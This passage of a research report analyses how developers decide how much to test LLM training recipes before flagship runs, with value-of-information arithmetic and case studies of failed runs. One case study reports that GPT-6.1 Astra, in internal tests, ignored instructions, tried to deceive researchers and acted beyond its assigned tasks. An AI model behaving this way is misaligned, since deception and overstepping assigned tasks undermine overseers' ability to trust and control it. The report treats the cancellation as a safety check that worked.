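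Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, combined several ways to reduce the resources each trial used. They tuned settings on a smaller model of the same family, gave longer runs to the more promising settings, and stopped any run whose reward collapsed or whose behavior changed too quickly. Like Yen and colleagues, they divided expected improvement by the resources used, in this case time. Individual trials ran up to 14.9 times as fast as with earlier methods.

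The final gain over BOHB, which combines Hyperband with Bayesian optimization, was much smaller. With the same time budget, their method brought a Llama model to an average of 73.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for BOHB. Random search reached 64.8%, and the standard settings reached 58.6%. BOHB therefore achieved more than nine-tenths of their method's improvement over the standard settings.

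A fitted curve can also predict the later progress of a single reinforcement learning run. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a formula fitted to the first 30% of the steps closely matched the rest. *LLMZero* (2026) instead used a language model to decide whether to stop a run. Every 15 minutes, the model compared the run's progress with that of the best completed run, and it stopped 62.1% of runs early. This cut GPU use by an estimated 40% to 60% across four tasks.

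The compute saved by early stopping is easier to measure than regret. Researchers can only find out how often early stopping discards the best candidate by finishing the runs they would have stopped, which uses up the savings. Bergsma and colleagues' comparison with the best setting is therefore more informative than a count of stopped runs, although it covers only one hyperparameter at a time.

### Why the last step is different

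In the example with 27 candidates, successive halving picks the winner after three candidates have trained for nine units each, so the final run of 27 units only shows how good that winner is. If the final run were the flagship, the last comparison would require three runs that each use a third of the flagship's compute. A run at Beam's largest tier uses only about 7% of the flagship's compute, so a comparison there would miss any curves that cross later.

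Developers sometimes make larger trial runs. *No Second Run* (2026) describes two pilots, stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, before a single main pretraining run. The main run then added new question-and-answer data and changed the proportions of the other sources. The pilots helped the developers improve the recipe but did not compare finished candidates at full scale.

The more elaborate methods need data that a flagship developer doesn't have. The predictor of Chen, Leong and colleagues learned from 30 full runs. Bergsma and colleagues' method needs no complete run at the target size, but it needs a partial run for every setting. Comparing five settings after 10% of training would use half the compute of a flagship run, or $8 million to $18 million at Beam's estimated pretraining cost. That might be worthwhile for a crucial setting, but not for dozens of proposed changes. A Gaussian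 process can forecast without any large runs, but the one Yen and colleagues used gives past results less weight the further they are from the new run in size or length. For a model far larger than any tested, it falls back on an assumed linear trend.

The reported regrets are also averages over many searches. Fredsgaard and colleagues' figure of 0.103 comes from 20 searches on each of 86 tasks, and a method with a low average can still make an occasional bad choice. On the small tiers, a developer makes hundreds of choices and can bring back a wrongly rejected candidate in the next round. At the last step, the developer makes only one choice and has already used the compute by the time the result is known.

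## What one more experiment is worth

Before a flagship run, a developer can nearly always test its recipe once more. Most of the search methods above require a testing budget set in advance, so they don't help the developer decide when to stop. In decision theory, a test's value depends on how its result could change the choice that follows. If the developer would launch the same recipe whatever the result, even an accurate test has no value for that choice.

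### The break-even probability

To find the expected value of a choice, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose that a new recipe works with probability p. If it works, it is worth G more than the old recipe, and if it fails, it is worth L less. Its expected value, compared with the old recipe, is

pG − (1 − p)L

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

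p* = L/(L + G)

The developer should launch the new recipe only if p is above p*. The value of p* is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain, 0.75 when the loss is three times the gain, and 0.9 when it is nine times the gain. In flagship runs, the loss is often several times the gain. A good change might save a tenth of the compute, while a change that makes training unstable can waste most of the run.

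Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H) in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. They report that doctors haven't used the rule widely because its thresholds often look implausible next to the ones doctors act on. Their revised model includes a weight for people who mind a harm more than they value an equal benefit. A developer that counts losses double and faces a loss three times the gain would have a p* of 6/7, or about 0.86.

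### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A new recipe gains 20 units with probability 0.6 and loses 60 with probability 0.4, while the old recipe is worth 0. Launching the new recipe untested is worth

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 60 = −12

so the developer should keep the old one, even though the new one will probably work. The break-even probability is 60/80, or 0.75.

The value of a test is the expected value of the best choice after seeing the result, minus the value of the best choice now. There is a 60% chance that a perfect test would show the new recipe is good, in which case the developer would adopt it and gain 20 units. Otherwise, the developer would keep the old recipe and lose nothing. The value of perfect information is therefore 0.6 × 20 = 12 units, and no test of this recipe can be worth more.

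Real tests make mistakes. If a test passes a share s of good recipes and a share f of bad ones, and the developer launches only after a pass, the test is worth

p·s·G − (1 − p)·f·L

A test that passes 90% of good recipes and 20% of bad ones is worth 10.8 − 4.8 = 6 units. If it passed 40% of bad ones instead, it would be worth only 10.8 − 9.6 = 1.2 units.

| Test | Chance that a recipe is good after a pass | Value of the test | Value minus a cost of 3 |
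|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of good, 20% of bad | 87% | 6 | 3 |
| Passes 90% of good, 40% of bad | 77% | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 12 | 9 |

If the false-pass rate were 45%, a pass would raise the chance of success only to 75%, the break-even point, so the test would be worthless. Because losses are larger than gains here, lowering the false-pass rate by ten points adds 2.4 units to the test's value, while raising the pass rate of good recipes by ten points adds only 1.2.

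A developer won't know that p is 0.6, but a rough estimate is enough. At a cost of 3, the better of the two imperfect tests is worth running for any p between 0.5 and 0.9. It is worth most, 10.5 units, when p is 0.75 and the developer has no reason to prefer either recipe. Below 0.5, too few recipes are good enough to justify the search, and above 0.9, the developer might as well launch without testing.

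### Repeating a small test or running a larger one

Suppose this test uses models with 0.5 billion active parameters. Seed noise may make a bad recipe look good, or the recipe may help at 0.5 billion and hurt at 23 billion. Repeating the test with new seeds corrects only for the noise.

If all the errors came from noise and the developer launched only after two passes, testing would be worth 0.6 × 0.81 × 20 − 0.4 × 0.04 × 60 = 8.76 units. The second test would add 2.76 of that. Only the 62% of recipes that passed the first test would need a second, so at 3 units per test it would take 1.86 units on average, less than it adds. If all the errors came from scale, the second test would give the same result as the first and add nothing.

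Most cases lie in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much several sources are worth when their errors are related. If n equally accurate tests have errors with correlation r between any two, together they are as precise as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent tests. This can't exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.8 no number of repeats is worth more than 1.25 independent tests.

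Drug researchers have met the same problem. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) distinguish a test's reliability, which repetition improves, from its predictive validity, which is how well it would rank candidates without noise. In their model, raising the correlation between a test and the real outcome by 0.1 can make up for screening 10 or even 100 times fewer candidates. That holds when good candidates are rare. They are less rare among recipe changes that experienced engineers propose, so the figure won't apply there. But a lab can still make the mistake they describe by running more experiments when it needs to make its experiments more relevant.

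A larger test is more relevant because it is closer in size to the flagship run. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, one run at 6 billion parameters takes as much compute as 144 runs at 0.5 billion. Suppose the larger test would pass 95% of the good recipes and 25% of the bad ones among those that passed the small test. Launching straight after a small-scale pass is worth 9.7 units on average, and running the larger test first raises this to 14.6. The larger test is therefore worth up to 4.9 units, and the developer runs it only if the recipe passes the small test.

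How much a result changes the forecast also depends on its tier in the ladder. Lourie and colleagues treat a scaling law as roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes and trace how an error at each size affects the forecast at the target. Suppose a ladder has tiers at 0.5, 1.1, 2.6 and 6 billion parameters and the target is 23.4 billion. Overestimating the removable loss by 1% at the top tier raises the forecast at the target by about 1.2%, while the same error at 1.1 billion changes it by less than 0.1%. Extra precision is therefore worth much more at the top tier than at 1.1 billion, although the middle tiers are still needed to show whether the line bends. Lourie and colleagues derive the number of runs at each size that minimizes the expected error for a given budget, but they haven't yet tried the plan.

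### When to stop testing

A developer can launch only one recipe, so testing a candidate becomes less valuable once it has a good alternative. Economists call a version of this choice the Pandora's box problem. Each closed box holds an unknown prize, opening it costs money, and the player keeps only the best prize found. In 1979 Martin Weitzman showed that each box has a reservation value v, which solves

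E[max(X − v, 0)] = c

where X is the prize and c the cost of opening the box. The player should open the box with the highest reservation value, as long as that value exceeds the best prize in hand.

In the example, 62% of recipes pass the small test, and a recipe that passes is worth 9.7 units on average. At a cost of 3, the equation is 0.62 × (9.7 − v) = 3, so v is about 4.8. If the developer already has another recipe worth 5 units more than the old one, it should not test this one.

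Ranking boxes by expected improvement alone can put them in the wrong order. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on such rules, gives an example where the player should first open the box with the smaller expected improvement, because they can still open another box afterwards. For deciding when to stop, though, *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) derives a simple rule, which is to stop when no candidate's expected improvement is worth the cost of evaluating it.

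*The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends Weitzman's rule to tests with several stages, including proxy runs that inform the choice but produce nothing a company could release. This is close to a scaling ladder. The extended rule is optimal if a result for one candidate gives no information about the others. On a real ladder, candidates share data, code and a baseline, so one surprising result can change what to expect from all of them. In that case, the paper shows, no rule that values each candidate separately is always optimal. Vu and colleagues checked their results on small problems with known probabilities, not on training runs.

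### What it costs to wait for the result

A test can cost more than its own chip time if other chips sit idle until the result arrives. A run at the top tier of Beam's ladder would take about two weeks on 600 chips and cost $1 million to $2.4 million. Leaving the other 5,500 or so chips reserved for the flagship idle during that time would cost another $10 million to $23 million. A developer would normally give those chips other work, so the real cost should be far lower if the developer has useful work ready.

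Delay also costs time. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* models a developer that must finish by a fixed date and gets better hardware the later it starts. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L that ends on that date achieves effective compute proportional to

L · e^(−gL)

This is highest at L = 1/g. *The Longest Training Run* calculated that with hardware progress alone, g was 0.281 and the best length was about 3.6 years. Adding growing budgets shortened it to about nine months. Epoch AI later updated the model, assuming that each year better algorithms cut compute needs threefold and hardware improves by a factor of 1.35. That gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and a best length of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

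Under the model, a run as short as Beam's pretraining gains little by waiting for general progress. One more day of training would add about 4.6% to the compute of a 22-day run, while starting a day later would add only about 0.4% through better hardware and algorithms. The same reasoning limits how long to wait for a test. A change with a compute efficiency of 1.07 is worth about a day and a half of such a run, so if the deadline is fixed, waiting longer than that for the change to pass its test loses more training than the change saves. The developer may still want the test, because it can use a proven change in later runs too, or because it fears a large loss.

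The model assumes smooth progress and a firm deadline, and it leaves out other uses for the chips. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* disputes that developers have chosen run lengths this way. The model is more useful as a check on arguments for delay than as a description of what developers do.

### Good recipes that fail the test

If a bad recipe passes the test, the developer finds out during the flagship run, but a good recipe that fails is never trained at scale, so nobody learns of the mistake. This makes strict tests look better than they are. In the example, a strict test that passes 60% of good recipes and 5% of bad ones is worth 7.2 − 1.2 = 6 units, the same as the lenient test that passes 90% and 20%. But about one launch in eight goes wrong after the lenient test, compared with one in nineteen after the strict one. A manager who counts failed launches would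 prefer the strict test and never see that it rejects four times as many good recipes.

*Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) nearly shows such a rejection. The study began with twelve small recipes and trained them for increasing amounts of time on two kinds of machine. The recipe that won after 12 hours had ranked ninth of twelve after 5 minutes and fourth of the remaining nine after the repeated 10-minute test. It stayed in the study partly because the rules reserved a place for it as the best recipe from an earlier study. The leader at 10 minutes finished third. The winner was also the largest finalist, and the short tests put it at a disadvantage because large models process fewer tokens in a fixed time. The random seeds also changed between stages, so the result illustrates the risk without measuring how large it is.

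Training three finalists for 12 hours took 144 GPU-hours, while continuing all nine recipes from the 10-minute test would have taken 432. Chavarro Polania points out that one of the six dropped recipes might have won.

Some good changes are rejected because the measurements can't detect their gains. Suppose ten changes each have a true compute efficiency of 1.03, which is below Reflection's noise threshold. If their gains multiply, rejecting all ten gives up a combined gain of 34%. Testing them together could reveal that gain, provided the bundle included no harmful changes. Larger gains can also go unnoticed on benchmarks where small models only guess.

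A developer can measure false rejections directly by promoting a few randomly chosen rejected recipes to the next tier and seeing how they do. In the example, 16% of the recipes that fail the lenient test are good. A developer has enough compute to run this audit on the lower tiers, but it would still miss recipes that help only near flagship scale.

### When a risky recipe is the better choice

The calculation so far gives the safe recipe a value of 0, but that value depends on competitors. If a rival has already released something better than the old recipe can produce, the resulting model may find no buyers. With V_good and V_bad for the new recipe's two outcomes and V_old for the old recipe, the break-even probability is

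p* = (V_old − V_bad)/(V_good − V_bad)

Suppose the rival's lead lowers the old recipe's value from 0 to −50, while the new recipe's outcomes are still 20 and −60. Then p* falls from 0.75 to 0.125. Launching the new recipe untested still has an expected value of −12, but this is now much better than the old recipe's −50.

The lead also changes what a test is worth. After failing the test that was worth 6 units, the new recipe still has a 16% chance of being good. That is above the 12.5% needed to justify launching it, so the developer should launch it whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. A company that stops testing when it falls behind may be acting rationally. But this assumes it has to train something. If it can sublet the chips or wait for a better idea, training neither recipe may be better.

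Epoch AI suggests that companies with little compute try risky ideas because they need large savings, while leading companies may keep to proven recipes because a failed risk costs more in a larger run. But if a larger run multiplies gains and losses equally, p* stays the same. A leader has reason to be more cautious only if its losses grow faster than its gains, for instance because customers already rely on its next model arriving on time.

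Risking a new recipe also makes more sense when a developer can limit its losses. If the developer could recognize a bad recipe and stop the run a quarter of the way through, the loss would fall from 60 units to 15. Then p* would be 15/35, or about 0.43, and launching the new recipe untested would be worth 6 units instead of −12.

### What researchers have applied to training runs

Very little published work applies this reasoning to large training runs, and no developer appears to have published a value-of-information calculation for a flagship run. Denain and Wu's estimates of how companies divide their compute spending suggest that companies value experiments highly, but the estimates cover total spending and don't show whether the next experiment would be worth running.

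The closest research is about which small runs to buy when fitting a scaling law. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) assigns each possible experiment a price and chooses a sequence that makes the law accurate at the target scale within a budget. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) reports saving up to 98.7% of the cost of training every model while producing accurate laws on a set of small language models. *SLDBench v2* (2026) tests AI agents, which must also decide when to stop buying runs. One of its tasks offers 173 past runs whose prices differ by a factor of about 15,000, then scores the agent's law on 58 larger runs it could not buy.

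These studies reward accurate forecasts, not good decisions. An experiment is most valuable when the choice is uncertain and a mistake would be expensive.

Economic models address related decisions. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) covers how much to spend on training, but not which recipe to train. It finds that, under its default assumption, training compute is growing faster than would maximize profit. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying AI now, running a pilot, and waiting, for companies that adopt AI systems rather than train them. In its model, full deployment now can become less attractive if an early system would benefit little from later progress. Similarly, a developer loses less by starting a flagship run early if it can add later improvements in mid-training or post-training.

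To do the full calculation, a developer could estimate gains and losses from its own costs and revenue, but the pass rates are much harder to estimate. A developer with records from several ladders could count how often recipes that passed at one tier failed at the next, but it would have only a few cases for the step from the top tier to the flagship.

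## Large runs that were abandoned or fell short

The press has covered several flagship runs that went badly. Most of the details come from unnamed sources, and the companies have confirmed only some of those details.

Large runs fail in three main ways. First, faulty chips, faulty software or unstable training can keep the developer from getting a finished model. (Meta's OPT-175B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 also ran into trouble, but both finished after restarts.) Second, the run can finish but produce a worse model than the developer expected. Third, the model can be good enough but arrive too late to compete or cost too much to serve. A trial on the actual chips may reveal hardware faults, and a scaling ladder may reveal a weak recipe, but neither can show what rivals will release in the meantime.

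### DeepSeek's run on Huawei chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a successful reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and tried to train its successor, R2, on new hardware. In the Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*, Olcott and Wu (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Their sources, three unnamed people, described persistent technical problems during training. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the team could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

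DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only for inference (running the finished model). OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* recounts that one of the newspaper's sources called the chip problems the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. R2 was still not out in mid-August, a delay of at least three months.

Huawei said that its CloudMatrix 384 server had more raw computing power than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, though it used 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some analysts saw problems with stability and with the connections between chips. Ritwik Gupta, a Berkeley researcher, said people also considered Huawei's software inferior. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's own link between chips has over ten times the speed of the standard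 one used with the Ascend 910C, although Huawei has since developed a faster link. Slow or unreliable links hurt training more than inference, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, while in inference a few chips can serve a user on their own. This is consistent with DeepSeek's decision to keep the Huawei chips for inference.

A small trial can easily miss this kind of problem. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 chips and stopped about once every five hours, or once per 31,000 chip-hours. If stoppages rise in proportion to the number of chips, a trial on 64 chips would stop about once every 20 days, and a two-week test would have an even chance of finishing without stopping. One day on all 6,144 chips would produce four or five stops and use about 5% of the run's compute. So if the Ascend faults were like this, a short trial on the full cluster would have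 been a better test than a long one on a few chips, even with a small model.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta apparently finished training Llama 4 Behemoth but never released it. Lockwood's *Llama 4* lists 288 billion active parameters out of 2 trillion, 32,000 chips and more than 30 trillion training tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, these figures give at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, about 16 times as much as Beam's pretraining and 23 times as much as Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models that Meta released.

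In April 2025, while Behemoth was still training, Meta's head of generative AI announced that it outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had reportedly planned to release the model that month, but it moved the date to June and then to "fall or later", according to the press report cited in Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, wrote that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress. Meta did not comment and had never publicly committed to a date, as Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) notes.

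In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Llama 4 Behemoth but was holding it back because of poor internal results. Senior staff at Meta's new superintelligence lab were reportedly considering a closed model instead. *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* (2025) summarizes the report.

The most specific explanation comes from SemiAnalysis, as reported by Analytics India Magazine. Partway through the run, according to SemiAnalysis, Meta changed how Behemoth assigned tokens to experts, which disrupted the experts' specialization and made training unstable. Meta also reportedly switched during the run from public web data to pages from its own crawler, which it then struggled to clean and deduplicate. Meta has not confirmed any of this.

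If SemiAnalysis is right, an ordinary ladder would probably have missed the routing problem, because each run on a ladder uses one recipe throughout. Meta could have tested the switch with little compute by training a small model halfway with the old routing and then changing it. The data problem is harder to detect early, because Microsoft AI found that redundant text does more harm as models grow. Even the smaller Llama 4 models were an imperfect test of Behemoth's recipe. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta removed the easiest 50% of training examples for those models but the easiest 95% for Behemoth.

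The lost compute can only be estimated. If each chip sustained 400 trillion FLOP per second, the run took about 36 million chip-hours, or 47 days. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for other companies, the run would have cost $54 million to $108 million, not counting post-training or experiments. Meta planned about $72 billion of capital spending that year, so the months it lost probably mattered more than the money.

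Meta did get some use out of Behemoth. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) describes how Meta presented it from the start as a model for teaching others. This is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Meta never disclosed how it did this, so outsiders can't tell how much Maverick gained. Maverick also came out while Behemoth was still training, so at best it learned from an unfinished version.

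### Orion and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's Orion training run also finished, and the company sold the model, but at a price few customers had reason to pay. OpenAI had meant Orion to become GPT-5. It had good reason to expect another large gain, because each earlier generation of its models had improved with more parameters and more data.

Seetharaman (2024), in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 project, code-named Orion, had fallen behind schedule. Unnamed people close to the project described at least two large runs, each lasting months, in which new problems came up and the results fell short of the researchers' hopes. At best, they said, Orion was better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it. The Journal estimated that six months of training could cost about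 half a billion dollars in computing alone. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model by mid-2024, according to the sources in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to outside developers because it was so expensive to run. OpenAI stopped offering it to them that July. The company therefore confirmed the press account's claim that the model was expensive to run, but not its claim that the model fell short of expectations.

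It could have worked out the running costs before training anything. Serving a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, so a model with ten times the active parameters needs about ten times the computation for every answer. Serving T tokens takes as much compute as training when

2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D

A popular model can pass that point within months, and after that its size affects serving costs more than training costs.

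OpenAI could not calculate how much customers would pay for a somewhat better model. A ladder forecasts loss, and Orion's loss may have been close to its forecast. A larger tier would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to compare the model's answers with those of cheaper models.

The alternatives were also improving, partly through OpenAI's own work. Its reasoning models improved substantially through reinforcement learning, without a much bigger base model. In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4.5 would be the last model to rely on the old pretraining approach alone. GPT-5 followed in August.

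### Two cancelled models in 2026

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. In May 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the company's next major model would come in June. In mid-July, Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the model was months behind schedule and that Google was still trying to improve its coding. Google had updated the training data in late June, but the results were worse than it had hoped. Bloomberg cited ten current and former employees. Google told Reuters that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and "shipping quickly" across a wide range of models.

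Google got those results within a few weeks of changing the data, which is too soon for a complete new flagship run. It was probably training an existing model further, so the failed update may have wasted much less compute than the original run used.

The reported causes are less clear. 凤凰网's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios story, reports that six current and former Google DeepMind employees partly blamed low morale. Google denied this. An employee who had worked on training gave another explanation, which seems more useful. The employee said that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT. If so, Google's tests may have worked well, and its mistake was choosing the wrong things to test for.

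*消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reported that by August SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. By then, Gemini ranked only eighth among AI labs on one index of model ability. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, with wider access to follow. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports Google's claim that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that some employees found the model lacking, but Google called this inaccurate.

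OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and told CTV News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. It also reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help and had planned to launch it in October.

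The testing worked as a safety check. Testing small models would have given little warning, because they can't do the long tasks in which this behavior appears. OpenAI could have looked for it in earlier checkpoints of the same model, and may have done so. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks before, so GPT-6.1 was probably further training on the same base model, in which case OpenAI could reuse most of the compute. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

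### What the delays cost

For most of these models the cost in money is unknown, but the delay is easier to estimate. At the yearly rates in Epoch AI's updated model of training length, threefold for algorithms and 1.35 for hardware, a delay of m months lets competitors gain effective compute by a factor of

(3 × 1.35)^(m/12)

even if they don't spend any more.

| Model | Main problem | Approximate delay | Competitors' gain |
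|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Too expensive for the improvement it offered | 8 months, to GPT-4.5 | 2.5 times |
| DeepSeek R2 | Training broke on new chips | at least 3 months | at least 1.4 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Weak coding while rivals improved | 3 months, to Gemini 4 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unsafe behavior | 1 month, to GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 times |
| Behemoth | Poor results after training | never released | |

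A developer would need about 14 independent recipe changes, each with a compute efficiency of 1.07, to make up for an eight-month delay. The comparison is rough because a developer also learns during a delay and can use some of that progress in its next model. Still, it suggests that a developer estimating the loss in the break-even formula should count the time a bad run would take as well as the chips.

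Salvaging part of a disappointing run lowers that loss. If the developer in the earlier example could recover 20 of the 60 units at risk by distilling the model into smaller ones, the break-even probability would fall from 0.75 to about 0.67. Distillation is most useful for a model like Orion, which is good but expensive to run, because the developer can use it to produce training data once instead of running it for every customer. It helps much less when the large model is hardly better than the small ones being trained on its output.

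### Why the failure rate is unknown

These cases became known because people were waiting for the models. Meta had advertised Behemoth, Pichai had given a date for Google's next model, and the whole industry was expecting a successor to R1. A company has no reason to disclose a disappointing model that it never announced.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many flagship runs there have been or what share of failures becomes public. Suppose developers had made 100 flagship runs, an invented number, and outsiders knew of five failures. The true failure rate would be 10% if half of all failures became public, but 50% if only a tenth did.

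Developers can announce a model and then not release it or explain why. Anthropic had described Claude 3.5 Opus as "coming soon", but SiliconANGLE noted in May 2025 that it still hadn't been released. The run may have failed, the model may have been too expensive to serve, or Anthropic may have decided to use the chips for something else. Developers can also hide a disappointing result by giving the model a lower version number. Without the leaks about Orion, GPT-4.5 might have looked like a planned intermediate release.

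The known cases are probably worse than the typical failure, since a small shortfall seldom makes the news. The reported causes are also less reliable than the dates, because an employee may see only one part of a project or have a grievance against its managers, and a company has reasons to deny a problem.

Denain and Wu's spending estimates don't settle the matter either, because they don't separate abandoned flagship runs from ordinary experiments.

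## Starting, postponing, repairing and stopping a run

A developer can postpone a flagship run, repair it partway through, restart it or abandon it. Repairs usually cost more the later they come, so developers check as much as they can before launch.

### Freezing the recipe

Reflection treats a launch like a software release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes "rev captains", one for each area of the work, who track the planned changes, coordinate the requirements each must meet, run the final checks and launch the job. The team makes a release branch, a copy of the code that changes during the run only for urgent repairs. It builds one software package from that branch and uses it for the run, debugging and every relaunch. If the loss behaves oddly during the run, the engineers can largely rule out a recent code change as the cause.

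Just before launch, the captain runs the final package and settings on fewer chips and compares the loss, the time per step and the peak memory use with the estimates. This catches a wrong setting or a memory shortage, but is much less likely to catch faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together.

Reflection also tests new hardware and low-level code well before a launch. It compares each fast routine with a simple reference version, using inputs that include extreme values. When it moves to a new cluster, it repeats runs from its scaling ladder to check that the loss stays the same. During one move, it found that a popular attention routine had a correctness problem at the attention head size Reflection was using. To resume experiments sooner, it switched to heads half that size, which more routines supported and which did no measurable harm.

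An improvement that isn't ready at the freeze usually waits for the next run. Delaying the launch for it is rarely worthwhile, since a change with a compute efficiency of 1.07 is worth only about a day and a half of a run like Beam's. Including it untested risks a conflict with the rest of the recipe. Adding it midway through the run can be worse, because the model has already adapted to its existing architecture. A mid-run change to how tokens reached experts reportedly helped ruin Llama 4 Behemoth.

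Data and software are safer to change during a run. Hugging Face planned three stages for SmolLM3, of 8 trillion, 2 trillion and 1.1 trillion tokens, and saved its best mathematics and code data for the later stages. The team improvised with the previous model, SmolLM2, building two new datasets and adding them partway through when mathematics and code scores fell behind their targets. A developer can therefore start a run before all its data is ready, provided the early stages don't need the missing data.

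Reflection similarly saved software fixes for a planned relaunch before the last 20% of Beam's steps. One of them, for a crash caused by expired login credentials, had missed the freeze. The share of time spent on useful training steps rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The last 20% of steps took 3.4 days, compared with about 4.3 days at the earlier rate.

### What to watch during the run

The most basic check compares the loss with the curve predicted from smaller models. Staff also watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the correction calculated for the parameters at each step. A sudden jump can mean training is becoming unstable. Reflection's system alerts the people on call when the loss or gradient moves far from its recent average, or when a failed job doesn't recover by itself in time.

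Mixture-of-experts models also need a check on how evenly tokens are spread across experts. If most tokens go to a few experts, the others learn little and the busy ones slow everything down. With perfect balance, each of Beam's 256 experts in a layer would process 3.1% of the tokens. At the end of pretraining, the busiest expert's load was only 1.04 times that, averaged across layers.

Collecting Beam's full set of health metrics initially took about 15 seconds, while a training step took about four, including interruptions. Reflection therefore collected the metrics only every 100 steps. After rewriting the system to collect them in about one second, it did so every ten steps.

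A smooth loss curve doesn't prove that the model is learning what it should, so developers also run benchmarks on checkpoints. Even benchmarks can miss a serious fault. While post-training SmolLM3, Hugging Face accidentally removed the system message from every training example, including the instructions that set the model's role. The scores looked fine, and fixing the fault didn't change them. The team found it only by chatting with the model, which didn't talk like a pirate when asked to.

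### Choosing a repair

When something looks wrong, the developer has roughly five options:

| Option | When it makes sense | What it costs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | A jump in loss is already fading | Nothing, if the loss recovers | More wasted steps if it doesn't |
| Lower the learning rate | Instability keeps returning | Slower learning | A worse final model |
| Go back to a checkpoint and skip data | The loss has shot up and stayed up | The steps since the checkpoint | The cause remains and the jump recurs |
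| Start again | The fault lies in the foundations | All training so far | A wrong diagnosis, and the same result |
| Stop early | More training isn't worth its price | The remaining improvement | Giving up just before a gain |

Waiting is often sensible at first. Restarting takes about an hour, which on Beam's 6,144 chips costs $31,000 to $71,000 at the prices used earlier, so a restart makes no sense for a disturbance that would fade in ten minutes. Going back to a checkpoint loses little work if the problem is recent. Reflection saved a full checkpoint every 250 steps, or roughly every 17 minutes. But the latest checkpoint may already contain the problem, and every extra day the developer goes back adds almost 5% to a 22-day run.

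Lowering the learning rate loses no finished work, but it departs from the schedule that the small models followed, so forecasts based on them become less reliable. The developer also cannot easily tell whether the repair worked, because the loss might have settled without it.

How easily a run can stop early depends on its learning-rate schedule, because much of the improvement comes when the rate falls toward the end. SmolLM3's rate fell only in the last stage, so the team could have ended the run early by starting that stage sooner. Beam's rate fell gradually along a curve fixed for the full run. If the team had stopped halfway, the rate would still have been high, and they would have needed a separate final decay to get the most from the model.

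### Money already spent

Suppose a run costs C in total and has used a share x of that. The finished model would be worth V as things stand, or W if the developer fixed the fault and started again. Counting only what is still to come, the choices are worth

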